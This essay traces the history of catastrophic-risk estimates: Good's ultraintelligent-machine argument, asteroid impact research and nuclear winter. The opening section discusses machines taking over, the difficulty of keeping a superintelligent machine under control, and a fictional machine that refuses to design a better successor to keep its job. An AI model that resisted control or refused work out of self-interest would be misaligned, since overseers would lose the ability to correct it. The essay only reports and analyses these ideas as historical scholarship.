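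Good defended the first premise against the engineer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that nobody should bother to build a machine as intelligent as a man when there is a cheaper and more usual way of making people. Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, they could "fairly probably" make it ultraintelligent for double the cost. He had argued this at greater length in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that creatures had been in human form for only about the last million. He therefore thought the hard part might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more.

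The time evolution took is a weak guide to how long engineers would need. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good raised the possibility that a brain above a certain size might have organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as companies and countries can when they grow too large, but he found other explanations of why people aren't cleverer more acceptable.

The third step is less secure than it looks. If people can build the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than people, can presumably build its equal. But it can build something better than itself only if its advantage over human designers is large enough for that harder task. Good defines the machine as one that can "far surpass" people, which makes a large enough advantage more likely but does not guarantee it.

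Good addressed the fourth step by discussing a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good called the explosion unquestionable, but most of the later dispute has been about the fifth step of his argument. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself, and every later machine does the same. After ten rounds, the latest machine is about 58 times as capable as the first. If each improvement is instead half the size of the one before (50%, then 25%, then 12.5%), capability never exceeds about 2.4 times the starting level, however many rounds follow. Good's premises are consistent with both cases, so whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

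### A megakeynes, sign uncertain

Good estimated what such a machine would be worth. Another writer had put the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more. Good used this sum as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, a million times as much. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a millikeynes, or £100 million, to build one. On those figures the project breaks even if its chance of success, $p$, satisfies

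$$p \times 10^{6} = 10^{-3}, \qquad \text{so } p = 10^{-9}$$

or one in a billion. As in Pascal's wager, the prize is so large that almost any chance of winning it seems good enough.

But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant, and this undermines his calculation. If a bad outcome would be as bad as a good one is good, building the machine has a negative expected value when the bad outcome is more likely. If it would be ten times as bad, any chance above 1 in 11 makes the expected value negative. Good did not extend his arithmetic to these cases.

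In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is partly circular, since people would have to trust the machine's advice before they had any way of controlling it. People who quote the sentence often leave out the condition, as organism.earth's page of quotations from Good and the New Statesman (2023) both do.

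In his conclusions Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would be the last invention people need make. He therefore gave the two together a probability of over 50%, and must have thought the machine alone at least as likely. He did not repeat the condition about docility there. If he meant it to apply, he was also saying that the machine would probably be safe. No such machine was built by 1978, the date he had guessed in 1962, or by the end of the century. One failed forecast is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave it only a little over 50%, because he should expect such forecasts to be wrong nearly half the time.

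The 1965 paper also contains almost everything needed for a probabilistic argument about extinction. Good defined reasoning as logic plus probability, recommended revising beliefs by Bayes's theorem, discussed choosing the option with the highest expected utility, and described estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred as a major difficulty. But he applied these ideas to how a machine could recognise speech and retrieve information, not to the danger from the machine itself.

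### From survival to extinction

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He was writing during the Cold War, and hoped that machines would solve the problems that microbes and people had created. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he joked, the two machines could meet at a summit and would presumably decide to merge, which might lead to world government.

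By 1998 Good had changed his mind. The New Statesman quotes an autobiographical fragment in which he, writing in the third person, suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings, and that the international competition his machines were supposed to overcome in 1962 made it impossible to stop them from taking over.

The remark comes from a biographical sketch that Good prepared when he received a computing award, and Barrat made it widely known in his book *Our Final Invention* (2013). Good never published an argument for his new view. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where he had taught for decades, reissued the opening of his paper with the word "survival" unchanged. The remark is good evidence that he had become pessimistic, but it gives no estimate and does not explain how machines in control would cause everyone's death.

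### Who gave odds, and of what

The table lists these texts' probability judgements about machines. Good's "odds on" is a betting term for a better than even chance.

| Author | Judgement of probability | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | "almost certainly" | that machines would surpass people within a thousand years, if they ever did |
| Von Neumann, 1955 | none | |
| Good, 1959 | none | he named extermination as one of two outcomes |
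| Wiener, 1960 | none | he warned of machines with the wrong purpose |
| Good, 1962 | "odds on" | that machine intelligence has no ceiling below human genius |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" | that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive by 2000 and be the last necessary invention |
| Good, 1998 | none; he "suspects" | extinction |

None of them gave odds of human extinction. Good came closest in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. That implies a worse chance without one, but he gave no figure for either. The dangers he had in mind came mostly from people and disease.

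Good's silence about the odds of extinction is harder to explain than Wiener's, because Good readily estimated dates and upper limits. One plausible reason is that he thought designers would decide the outcome, which would make its probability less useful to him. In 1959 he followed his mention of extermination with advice on which aim to give the machines. The Army planners who set limits for accidental nuclear explosions also expected engineers to control the result, but they had to approve particular weapons, and in 1965 there was no ultraintelligent machine to approve.

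Later writers on AI risk did read Good. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two researchers at an institute devoted to the subject, begin by asking how likely an intelligence explosion is and what would follow from it. They cite Turing's 1951 work, four of Good's papers and von Neumann as earlier discussions of these questions. The evidence for Wiener's influence is weaker. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes that passages of his article overlap strongly with themes already familiar there, which suggests that at least some people had reached the same ideas before they read him.

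## Asteroid impacts become a measured hazard, 1980 to 2026

Wiener and Good had no past catastrophe to study when they warned about machines. In the late 1970s, a group at Berkeley found evidence of an ancient catastrophe in a gorge near Gubbio, Italy. The physicist Luis Alvarez, who had worked on the wartime bomb project, and his son Walter, a geologist, were studying a layer of clay about a centimetre thick. The limestone below the clay contains plankton from the Cretaceous period, the last age of the dinosaurs. Nearly all of those species are missing from the limestone just above the clay.

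The Alvarezes wanted to know how long the clay had taken to settle, and hoped to estimate this from the amount of iridium in it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust, probably because most of the planet's iridium sank into the core, but meteorites contain much more of it. If meteorite dust falls steadily on the sea floor, a layer that took longer to form should hold more iridium.

### The iridium layer

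*Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction* (Alvarez et al., 1980) reported measurements of 28 elements in the rocks around Gubbio. Twenty-seven followed similar patterns, but iridium rose about thirtyfold in the clay at the Cretaceous-Tertiary boundary, from 0.3 to 9.1 parts per billion. Iridium rose 160-fold at the same boundary in Denmark and 20-fold in New Zealand.

They first tested whether the iridium had come from a nearby exploding star. Such a star should also have scattered a rare form of plutonium, and they found none. The star's iridium would probably have had an unusual mix of isotopes, but the mix in the clay matched ordinary iridium to within 1.5%. They concluded that the iridium came from inside the solar system, and proposed that an asteroid had brought it.

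To estimate the asteroid's mass, they worked out how much meteorite material would supply that much iridium over the whole planet:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\text{iridium per square centimetre} \times \text{area of the Earth}}{\text{share of iridium in meteorites}}$$

This gave about 74 billion tonnes, but only material that reached the stratosphere would have spread worldwide. About 22% of the material thrown up by the volcano Krakatoa in 1883 got that high, so they divided by 0.22 and got 340 billion tonnes, equal to a ball of rock 6.6 km across. They admitted that a volcano might be a poor guide to an impact. But an error in the mass would have a smaller effect on the diameter, because doubling the mass of a ball adds only 26% to its diameter.

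They checked the result against other evidence:

| Evidence | Diameter of the asteroid |
|---|---|
| Iridium in the Italian clay | 6.6 km |
| Iridium in the Danish clay, which holds ten times as much | 14 km |
| Amount of clay in the layer, if it is fallen dust | 7.5 km |
| Size of asteroid that hits about once in 100 million years | 10 km |
| Dimming of sunlight after Krakatoa | consistent with the others, but too rough for a figure |

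Their final estimate was 10 km, give or take 4 km. The fourth row is weaker support than the others because the researchers chose 100 million years partly to fit the intervals between earlier mass extinctions.

"Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction" (1980) calculated that an asteroid about 10 km wide would hit with the energy of 100 million megatons of TNT, two million times that of the largest Soviet bomb, and throw up about 60 times its own mass in pulverised rock. Krakatoa's dust had stayed in the stratosphere for over two years, and radioactive carbon from nuclear tests had shown that air mixes between the hemispheres within about a year. The paper therefore predicted several years of darkness worldwide. Plants would stop growing, and the animals that depended on them would starve. Many land plants could grow back from seeds and roots, but no land vertebrate heavier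 than about 25 kg is known to have survived the extinction.

### Objections, and a crater in Mexico

The palaeontologist Michael Benton, quoted in Discover's *The Day Everything Died*, recalled that most geologists and palaeontologists met the idea with "instant ridicule and derision". Geologists had favoured slow causes since the 1830s. There were also specific objections, and the 1980 paper discussed one of them at length.

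The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and rocks preserve its direction. At Gubbio the plankton died out during one magnetic period, but in New Mexico the last dinosaur fossils appeared to lie in rocks from the next. If so, the dinosaurs had outlived the plankton, and one impact could not have killed both. Alvarez and colleagues predicted that the gap would prove to be a mistake. Most researchers now think the two groups died out together.

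The hypothesis also implied a crater about 200 km wide, and in 1980 nobody knew of one that size and age. In 1991 Alan Hildebrand and colleagues identified a buried structure near Chicxulub, on Mexico's Yucatán coast, as the likely site. Early estimates put it at roughly 200 km across. In 2010 a panel of 41 scientists reviewed two decades of research and concluded that the Chicxulub impact had caused the extinction. Some geologists still argue that volcanic eruptions in India contributed. Researchers have since moved the date of the extinction from 65 to 66 million years ago, and later models reduced the estimated length of the darkness from years to many months.

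According to Beard and Torres, few people took human extinction seriously before the later twentieth century partly because there was no agreed way it could happen. Cuvier had shown that species disappear, and Arago had calculated the odds of a collision. The Alvarez paper linked a collision to an extinction and explained how the impact could have caused it.

### From a past extinction to a future risk

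An impact as large as Chicxulub is too rare to account for much of the risk to people alive today. Smaller impacts are more common, and one could kill billions of people without wiping out many species. Researchers therefore needed to know how often impacts of each size occur, and how large one must be to cause a worldwide disaster.

NASA held a workshop on these questions in Snowmass, Colorado, in 1981 but never published the proceedings. The workshop still influenced most later research, according to *The Impact Hazard* (1993), by the planetary scientists David Morrison and Clark Chapman and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who studied how people judge risks.

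The best record of past impacts is on the Moon. Wind, water and moving continents have erased most of the Earth's craters, but the Moon's dark plains have kept theirs for about three billion years. The lunar record also avoids an observer selection effect. People could not have evolved on a planet that had suffered a sterilising impact, so the Earth's record may make such impacts look rarer than they are.

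Telescope observations provide a separate check on the impact rate. In 1980 astronomers estimated that about 700 asteroids wider than 1 km crossed the Earth's orbit, and that each would take about 200 million years, on average, to hit the Earth. The number of asteroids falls roughly with the square of their diameter, so about 270 of the 700 would be wider than 1.6 km, and together they would produce about one impact every 730,000 years. Morrison and his co-authors used lunar craters to estimate one impact of that size every 500,000 years. The estimates are close for such different kinds of evidence, especially since the craters also include comet impacts.

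Astronomers cannot tell from the average impact rate whether an asteroid is about to hit. By the end of 1992 they had catalogued only 163 asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit, including fewer than 10% of those around 1 km wide. At the request of Congress, a NASA group led by Morrison proposed a search called Spaceguard, after a warning system in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. As Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro describe the plan, six telescopes with 2.5-metre mirrors would be spaced around the world, and computers would search their images for moving objects. The group expected the search to find nearly all the large asteroids in about 25 years instead of several centuries.

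The plan concentrated on asteroids because a survey can usually find them decades before an impact. Comets from the outer solar system would give at most about a year's warning, and Morrison and his co-authors attributed roughly a quarter of the total risk to them.

### A 1 in 20,000 chance of death

Chapman and Morrison published their best-known estimate in *Nature* in 1994. The 1993 chapter explains the reasoning, using almost the same inputs. It defines a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mainly by blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. It puts the threshold at 500,000 megatons, the energy of a stony asteroid about 1.6 km wide.

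1. *Frequency.* Impacts at or above the threshold happen about once in 500,000 years.
2. *Deaths.* Each one kills about 1.5 billion people, or slightly over a quarter of the population in 1993.
3. *Yearly risk.* A person's chance of dying this way in any one year is therefore 1/500,000 × 1/4, or 1 in 2 million.
4. *Lifetime risk.* Over a life of seventy years, this comes to

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} \times 70 \approx \frac{1}{29{,}000}$$

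The paper also estimates that tsunamis from large ocean impacts would kill hundreds of people a year on average. At 500 deaths a year, the lifetime risk rises to about 1 in 24,000, close to the published estimate of 1 in 20,000.

Morrison and colleagues thought they knew the rate of impacts to within a factor of two, but that the threshold for a global catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower than their estimate. This gave a range for the lifetime risk from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. They were least certain how farming and society would cope. Few countries store a year's supply of food, but nobody knew how many people would starve if the harvest failed everywhere. The figure of 1.5 billion deaths in their calculation is an assumption that follows from their definition of a global catastrophe.

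The estimate has most of the features of a probabilistic argument, including a single scale for comparing impacts with familiar dangers. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* reported the researchers' claim that a person is as likely to die from an impact as in a plane crash. Plane crashes, however, kill people nearly every year, while impacts would kill nobody for thousands of years and then perhaps a billion people at once.

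The average interval between impacts is easy to misread. Slovic and a colleague told 200 students in Oregon that scientists expect an impact that threatens civilisation every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, and 38% agreed that no such asteroid would appear for thousands of years. That interval is only an average, so an impact is as likely next year as in any other year. Morrison and his co-authors noted that many of their scientific colleagues had made the same mistake as the students.

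### Why rare impacts dominate the total

In 1908 an asteroid or comet exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened trees across about a thousand square kilometres. Similar explosions happen every few centuries, so one might expect them to be the main danger. The 1993 figures imply otherwise:

| Kind of impact | Average deaths | How often | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion like Tunguska | 14,000 | every few centuries | tens |
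| Large impact in deep water | about 10 million | every few tens of thousands of years | hundreds |
| Impact just above the global threshold | 1.5 billion | every 500,000 years | 3,000 |
| Impact like Chicxulub | 5 billion | every 100 million years | 50 |

Blast damage alone would not produce this pattern. An impact with ten times the energy destroys about 4.6 times the area but is only about a sixth as common, so large impacts would contribute slightly less to the total than small ones.

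The pattern comes mostly from the jump in deaths at the global threshold. By the authors' formula, the blast from a million-megaton impact on land would kill about 20 million people. They assumed that failed harvests would kill 1.5 billion, 75 times as many. Above the threshold, deaths can only increase about fourfold before everyone is dead, while impacts keep getting rarer, so the expected loss peaks just above the threshold.

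Asteroids and comets can be much larger than it would take to threaten the whole world. Other natural disasters are more limited in size. Rock can bear only so much strain before it slips, which limits earthquakes, and a storm can hold only so much water. Very large volcanic eruptions are the main possible exception.

The risk of human extinction adds little to the average death toll. Morrison and his co-authors estimated the chance of a large comet causing it at less than 1 in 100 million a year, or less than 1 in a million a century. Ord's later figure is consistent with this.

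### The Torino and Palermo scales

As astronomers found more asteroids, they began to announce possible collisions, and newspapers reported them. In 1999 the planetary scientist Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the Torino scale to help the public judge these reports. It rates the risk from 0 (virtually none) to 10 (a certain collision that would cause a global catastrophe), based on the probability and energy of the impact. According to Adler (2005), in *Impact risk scale revised*, astronomers reworded the scale after several controversial warnings to inform people without alarming them needlessly.

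Specialists wanted a more exact measure than the Torino scale. In *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002) pointed out that the scale gives an asteroid the same score whether the possible impact is 90 days or 90 years away. The scale also covers only the next hundred years, and because it uses whole numbers, two nearly identical cases can receive different scores.

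Their alternative, the Palermo scale, compares the chance that a particular asteroid will hit with the chance that any object of the same energy or more will hit before then:

$$P = \log_{10} \frac{p}{f_B\,T} \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.03\,E^{-4/5}$$

Here $p$ is the asteroid's chance of hitting, $T$ is the number of years until the possible impact, and $E$ is its energy in megatons. The background rate $f_B$ is the average number of impacts per year with at least that energy. A score of 0 means the asteroid is as likely to hit as other objects are to cause an impact of at least that energy over the same period. Each step of 1 is a factor of ten, so −2 means it is only 1% as likely.

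Chesley and colleagues based the background rate on Chapman and Morrison's figures, which come mainly from lunar craters. An asteroid's score today therefore depends partly on impacts from up to three billion years ago.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review written at NASA, puts the first estimate at about 0.05%. By 28 January 2025 the chance had reached 1%, and the asteroid moved up to level 3 on the Torino scale. The chance of impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February.

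The Palermo score at the peak depends on three inputs:

- *Probability.* $p$ was 0.031.
- *Time.* 22 December 2032 was 7.84 years away.
- *Energy.* Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* compares the asteroid's energy to 500 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kilotons each, that comes to 7.5 megatons.

A NASA table reproduced in R&D World gives the asteroid's speed relative to the Earth as 13.26 km per second, before the Earth's gravity speeds it up to about 17 km per second. At that speed, the impact of a stony asteroid 55 metres wide would release about 8 megatons of energy.

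With 7.5 megatons, the background rate is

$$f_B = 0.03 \times 7.5^{-4/5} \approx 0.0060 \text{ per year}$$

or about one impact every 167 years. The chance of a background impact before the date in 2032 was therefore about 0.0060 × 7.84, or 4.7%, and the score was

$$P = \log_{10} \frac{0.031}{0.047} \approx -0.18$$

The European Space Agency's score was −0.20, according to ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). In the agency's own calculation, the chance of impact peaked at 2.8%.

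Even at its peak, the chance of 2024 YR4 hitting Earth was only about two-thirds of the chance that some other object of at least the same energy would hit. ESA estimated that there are about half a million asteroids of roughly that size, and astronomers knew of fewer than 20,000. The asteroid Apophis had scored +1.07 in 2004, even though its chance of hitting peaked at only 2.7%, because it is about 335 metres wide and impacts by such large objects are much rarer.

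New observations quickly lowered the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reported that it fell to 1.5% on 19 February. The International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) put it at 0.004% by 23 February. The Watchers' *Impact probability for asteroid 2024 YR4 drops to 0.0017%* (2025) reported a further fall two days later, along with a 1.7% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon.

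The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon later rose to 4.3%. By then the asteroid was becoming too faint for telescopes other than the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers used to observe it on 18 and 26 February 2026. On 5 March, NASA (2026) ruled out a collision and predicted that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 km.

The earlier rise in the estimated chance of impact did not mean that astronomers had made a mistake. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1,270,000 km long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of impact is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 400,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten the line again and leave the Earth off it, the chance drops to zero. A correctly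 calculated 3% chance of impact should end up at zero 97 times out of 100.

Binzel told Felton (2025), in *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous*, that "Nature already has settled the question." The asteroid was always going to miss Earth, and the 3.1% chance of impact reflected astronomers' uncertainty about its path.

### A lower risk under the same sky

Surveys have lowered the estimated risk from large asteroids. Astronomers can give an undiscovered asteroid only the average chance of hitting Earth, but once they find it and calculate its orbit, they can usually rule out a collision for the next century.

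Chapman (2004), in *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, estimated that astronomers had found well over half of about 1,100 asteroids wider than 1 km. In 2011 NASA announced that they had found more than 90%, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the following century. If asteroids made up three-quarters of the original risk and comets the rest, as the 1993 chapter assumed, finding 90% of the asteroids leaves

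$$0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.325$$

or about a third of the original estimate. The asteroids are still there, in the same orbits. Had one been on a collision course, finding it would have raised the estimate to nearly 100%, although it would also have given people time to respond.

The Palermo scale uses the long-term average estimated from lunar craters as its background risk. Chesley and his co-authors noted that people also use "background" to mean the risk from undiscovered objects, which shrinks as the catalogue fills. The scale doesn't use that figure because an asteroid's score would then rise whenever astronomers found other asteroids, even if its own chance of hitting Earth stayed the same.

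### Weapons laboratories and disaster stories

Impact research has had ties to nuclear weapons from early on. In the 1950s the geologist Eugene Shoemaker studied craters left by nuclear tests in Nevada and used them to show that an impact had made Meteor Crater in Arizona. He later produced the impact rates that Chapman and Morrison used. The 1993 chapter estimated blast damage partly from the US government's manual on the effects of nuclear weapons. Researchers also worried that a government might mistake an exploding meteor for a nuclear attack, although there is no public record of a meteor ever adding to Cold War tensions.

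In 1992, Los Alamos hosted a workshop on intercepting asteroids. Edward Teller, who had asked fifty years earlier whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, was among those who favoured using nuclear explosives. Sagan and Ostro objected that the ability to deflect asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves, because a country that could push one away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

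The literary scholar Doug Davis argued in *A Hundred Million Hydrogen Bombs* (2001) that Cold War culture shaped the impact theory. His title refers to the 1980 Alvarez paper's estimate of the asteroid's energy. In his account, decades of imagining nuclear war had made sudden worldwide destruction familiar, and scientists described the death of the dinosaurs in similar terms. The Alvarez paper offers some support, since it gave the impact's energy in megatons and used data from bomb tests. But the Alvarezes found the iridium unexpectedly, while trying to measure how long the clay layer had taken to form.

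In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, argued that asteroid researchers borrowed from science fiction a story in which technology saves the world from a threat in space. She thought this story, in which a weapon is needed to end the threat, drew astronomers towards military scientists, including some from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. In her view, the asteroid threat then helped to justify putting weapons in space.

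The idea of using technology against a threat from space is older than the Cold War. Beard and Torres report that Lord Byron imagined people using steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Not all researchers chose weapons, either. Spaceguard was a plan for telescopes, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, without explosives. Still, Mellor's argument may help explain why weapons designers took up the subject so readily and why some preferred nuclear solutions.

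Neither argument gives a reason to distrust the estimated rate of impacts. Anyone with suitable images can count lunar craters, and astronomers can track an asteroid and calculate its path for themselves. NASA, ESA and a third group in Italy did so for 2024 YR4, and their early estimates differed by less than 20%. No comparable record supports estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

Cultural influence could more easily have affected the estimated number of deaths. Chapman and Morrison compared the climate after a large impact with nuclear winter, the cooling that researchers had predicted if soot from cities burned in a nuclear war blocked the Sun. They assumed that a quarter of humanity would die, which no observation has tested. Without that assumption, the lifetime risk of 1 in 20,000 would be far lower.

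## Nuclear winter and the size of the loss, 1982 to 2026

Research on asteroid impacts helped to produce the idea of nuclear winter, which asteroid researchers later used to estimate how many people would starve after an impact. In a 1985 report, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, traced the idea to several recent papers, including the Alvarez paper on the dinosaurs and a 1982 article by the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks.

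### From dust to smoke

Until then, most experts had expected a nuclear war to have little effect on the climate. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022) describes a 1975 National Academy panel that compared the dust from a war to that from a large volcanic eruption and concluded that the climate would probably stay within its normal range.

Crutzen had recently collected smoke from burning forests in Brazil. When he reviewed the panel's report, he saw that it focused on dust and largely overlooked smoke from burning forests and industrial centres. He and Birks argued that this smoke could block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. According to Physics Today, they also suggested that burning cities might produce more smoke than forests, especially where people stored oil.

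Five American scientists then calculated how the smoke would affect temperatures. Richard Turco had been modelling the haze after the dinosaur impact. James Pollack and Brian Toon had become interested in dust because a giant storm had cooled Mars, and had then studied volcanoes with Carl Sagan. The fifth, Thomas Ackerman, worked with Toon. They adapted their volcano models to a nuclear war and published the results in *Science* in December 1983 as *Nuclear winter*. Colleagues called it the TTAPS paper, after the authors' initials.

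The five openly hoped to promote arms control, and Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, weeks before the paper came out. That is a reason to check their results against work by people with other aims. According to Portside (2024), an internal study from the same year at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that a full-scale war could cool continental land by up to 30°C and cut the light reaching the Northern Hemisphere by at least 90%.

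### How burning cities could cool the land

In 1990 the TTAPS authors reviewed seven years of research. Their central estimates, from Turco, Toon and colleagues, in *Climate and Smoke*, show how each step leads to the next:

1. *Fires.* A full-scale war burns about 5 billion tonnes of material, mostly wood.
2. *Soot.* About 1% of the burned wood turns into soot, but the share is 6% for oil, 8% for plastics and 10% for asphalt roofing. The total is 105 million tonnes.
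3. *Rain.* Rain from clouds that form over the fires washes out 20% of the soot, leaving 84 million tonnes.
4. *Sunlight.* Winds spread the rest over the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of 255 million square kilometres. Each gram of soot absorbs as much light as a perfectly black sheet of 7 square metres.

The last step gives the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the smoke blocks light:

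$$\tau = \frac{84 \times 10^{12}\ \text{g} \times 7\ \text{m}^2/\text{g}}{2.55 \times 10^{14}\ \text{m}^2} \approx 2.3$$

A fraction $e^{-\tau}$, or about 10%, of the light from an overhead Sun gets through the smoke. Less gets through when the Sun is low, because its light crosses more smoke.

The soot heats the air around it while the ground below cools. Land cools faster than the sea, so the middle of a continent cools most. Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* that a fall of 1°C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, and that a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out the American wheat and maize crops even if farms were otherwise undamaged.

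How long the cold lasts depends largely on how high the soot rises. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above most of the weather, can stay there for years.

The central estimate is very uncertain. Turco and colleagues calculated an optical depth of 0.24 when they used the lowest plausible value at every step, and 10.4, more than forty times as much, when they used the highest.

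Nobody can test the whole chain, but natural events provide evidence about parts of it. In 1987, wildfire smoke lay over the Klamath River valley, on the Oregon-California border, for three weeks, and daytime temperatures fell as much as 20°C below normal. *Nuclear winter* (2010), by the climate scientist Alan Robock, also cites volcanic eruptions, Martian dust storms and ordinary cooling at night as supporting evidence. These cases are good evidence that smoke and dust cool the ground, but much weaker evidence about how much soot a burning modern city would produce.

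### The baseline war and the 100-megaton war

The TTAPS authors calculated the effects of several dozen possible wars. Two became especially well known:

| | Baseline war | War against cities |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the explosions | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Share of the energy aimed at cities and industry | 20% | 100% |
| Daylight, averaged over the hemisphere | a few per cent of normal | a few per cent of normal |
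| Land temperature | about −15 to −25°C at the coldest | below freezing for months |

In the baseline war, 12,000 square kilometres of city centres and 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn. The paper's assumptions imply about 13 million tonnes of smoke from the centres and 124 million from the suburbs, so the result depends heavily on how well suburbs burn.

The smaller war used less than 1% of the world's strategic arsenals, and Sagan called its effects perhaps the most striking result of the study. The war was so damaging mainly because every bomb hit a city. Sagan and his colleagues also assumed that 3.3% of the material burned in city centres would rise as smoke, three times the share in the baseline war.

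Sagan inferred from such cases that a war would cause a climatic catastrophe above a rough threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, and he wanted them to cut their arsenals below the threshold.

The one-dimensional TTAPS model followed heat and smoke up and down a single column of air, without winds to carry smoke sideways or bring warm air in from the sea. Sagan expected a three-dimensional model to reduce the cooling by about 30%, for example from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out of his discussion to keep "a small margin of safety". He also left out some effects that would make the cold last longer. For example, heated smoke can stabilise the air and so slow the smoke's removal.

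### A forecast without the odds of war

The TTAPS paper predicted what would follow a nuclear war, and left open how likely a war was. A full estimate of the expected loss from extinction would need four quantities:

$$P(\text{war}) \times P(\text{severe cooling} \mid \text{war}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{severe cooling}) \times \text{loss}$$

The paper dealt with the second of these, but gave results for different wars and assumptions rather than a probability. Biologists dealt with the third in a companion paper, *Long-term biological consequences of nuclear war* (Ehrlich et al., 1983), and wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded". That wording could describe a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10 million chance.

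Tegmark compares the world's nuclear weapons to a device with two dials, one for its explosive power and one for the chance that it goes off in any year. Research on nuclear winter examined the effects of a given explosive power, but Sagan thought the findings might also reduce the chance of nuclear war. A convincing first strike against land targets would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to cross his threshold for nuclear winter, so the attacking country would freeze even if nobody fired back. Leaders who understood this would be less likely to attack. Sagan compared the situation to Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine, which deters only those who know it exists.

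Sagan also saw that the same forecast could make war more likely. A government might build small, accurate warheads that burrow into the ground and destroy missile silos without starting large fires, hoping to disarm an enemy without causing a nuclear winter. Unlike an asteroid impact, a war can become more or less likely depending on how much damage leaders expect it to do.

There is some evidence that the warnings affected policy. Beard and Torres report that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been a major influence on ending proliferation. The American Institute of Physics, however, says the warnings probably influenced only some policymakers.

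### Five hundred trillion people

Some people argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. Sagan replied that this left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years and a future of 10 million years, which he considered typical for a successful species:

$$5 \text{ billion} \times \frac{10{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}}{100 \text{ years}} = 500 \text{ trillion people}$$

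Sagan's total of 500 trillion people implies a population of about 5 billion, slightly more than were alive in 1983, though he did not state that figure. He concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for a war that killed hundreds of millions, since 500 trillion is a million times 500 million.

Earlier estimates, such as Kahn's table of war deaths, had counted the dead among people already alive, and Chapman and Morrison's later work on asteroids did the same. In the nineteenth century, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick had described extinction as the worst crime a utilitarian could imagine, but Sagan put a number on the loss.

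Sagan's total depends on how long humans would otherwise survive. If they lasted 1 million years instead of 10 million, the total would be 50 trillion people. If they faced a 1% chance of extinction from other causes in every century, they could expect to last about 10,000 years, long enough for roughly 500 billion people, or a thousandth of Sagan's total. So the more likely someone thinks extinction from other causes is, the fewer future lives they should expect any one disaster to prevent.

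Sagan's count also faces a moral objection, because it treats a person who is never born as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, said that utilitarians want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the 500 trillion people who would never be born do not add to the loss. Sagan did not rely on the number alone, though, and also listed culture, science and the efforts of everyone's ancestors among the things extinction would destroy.

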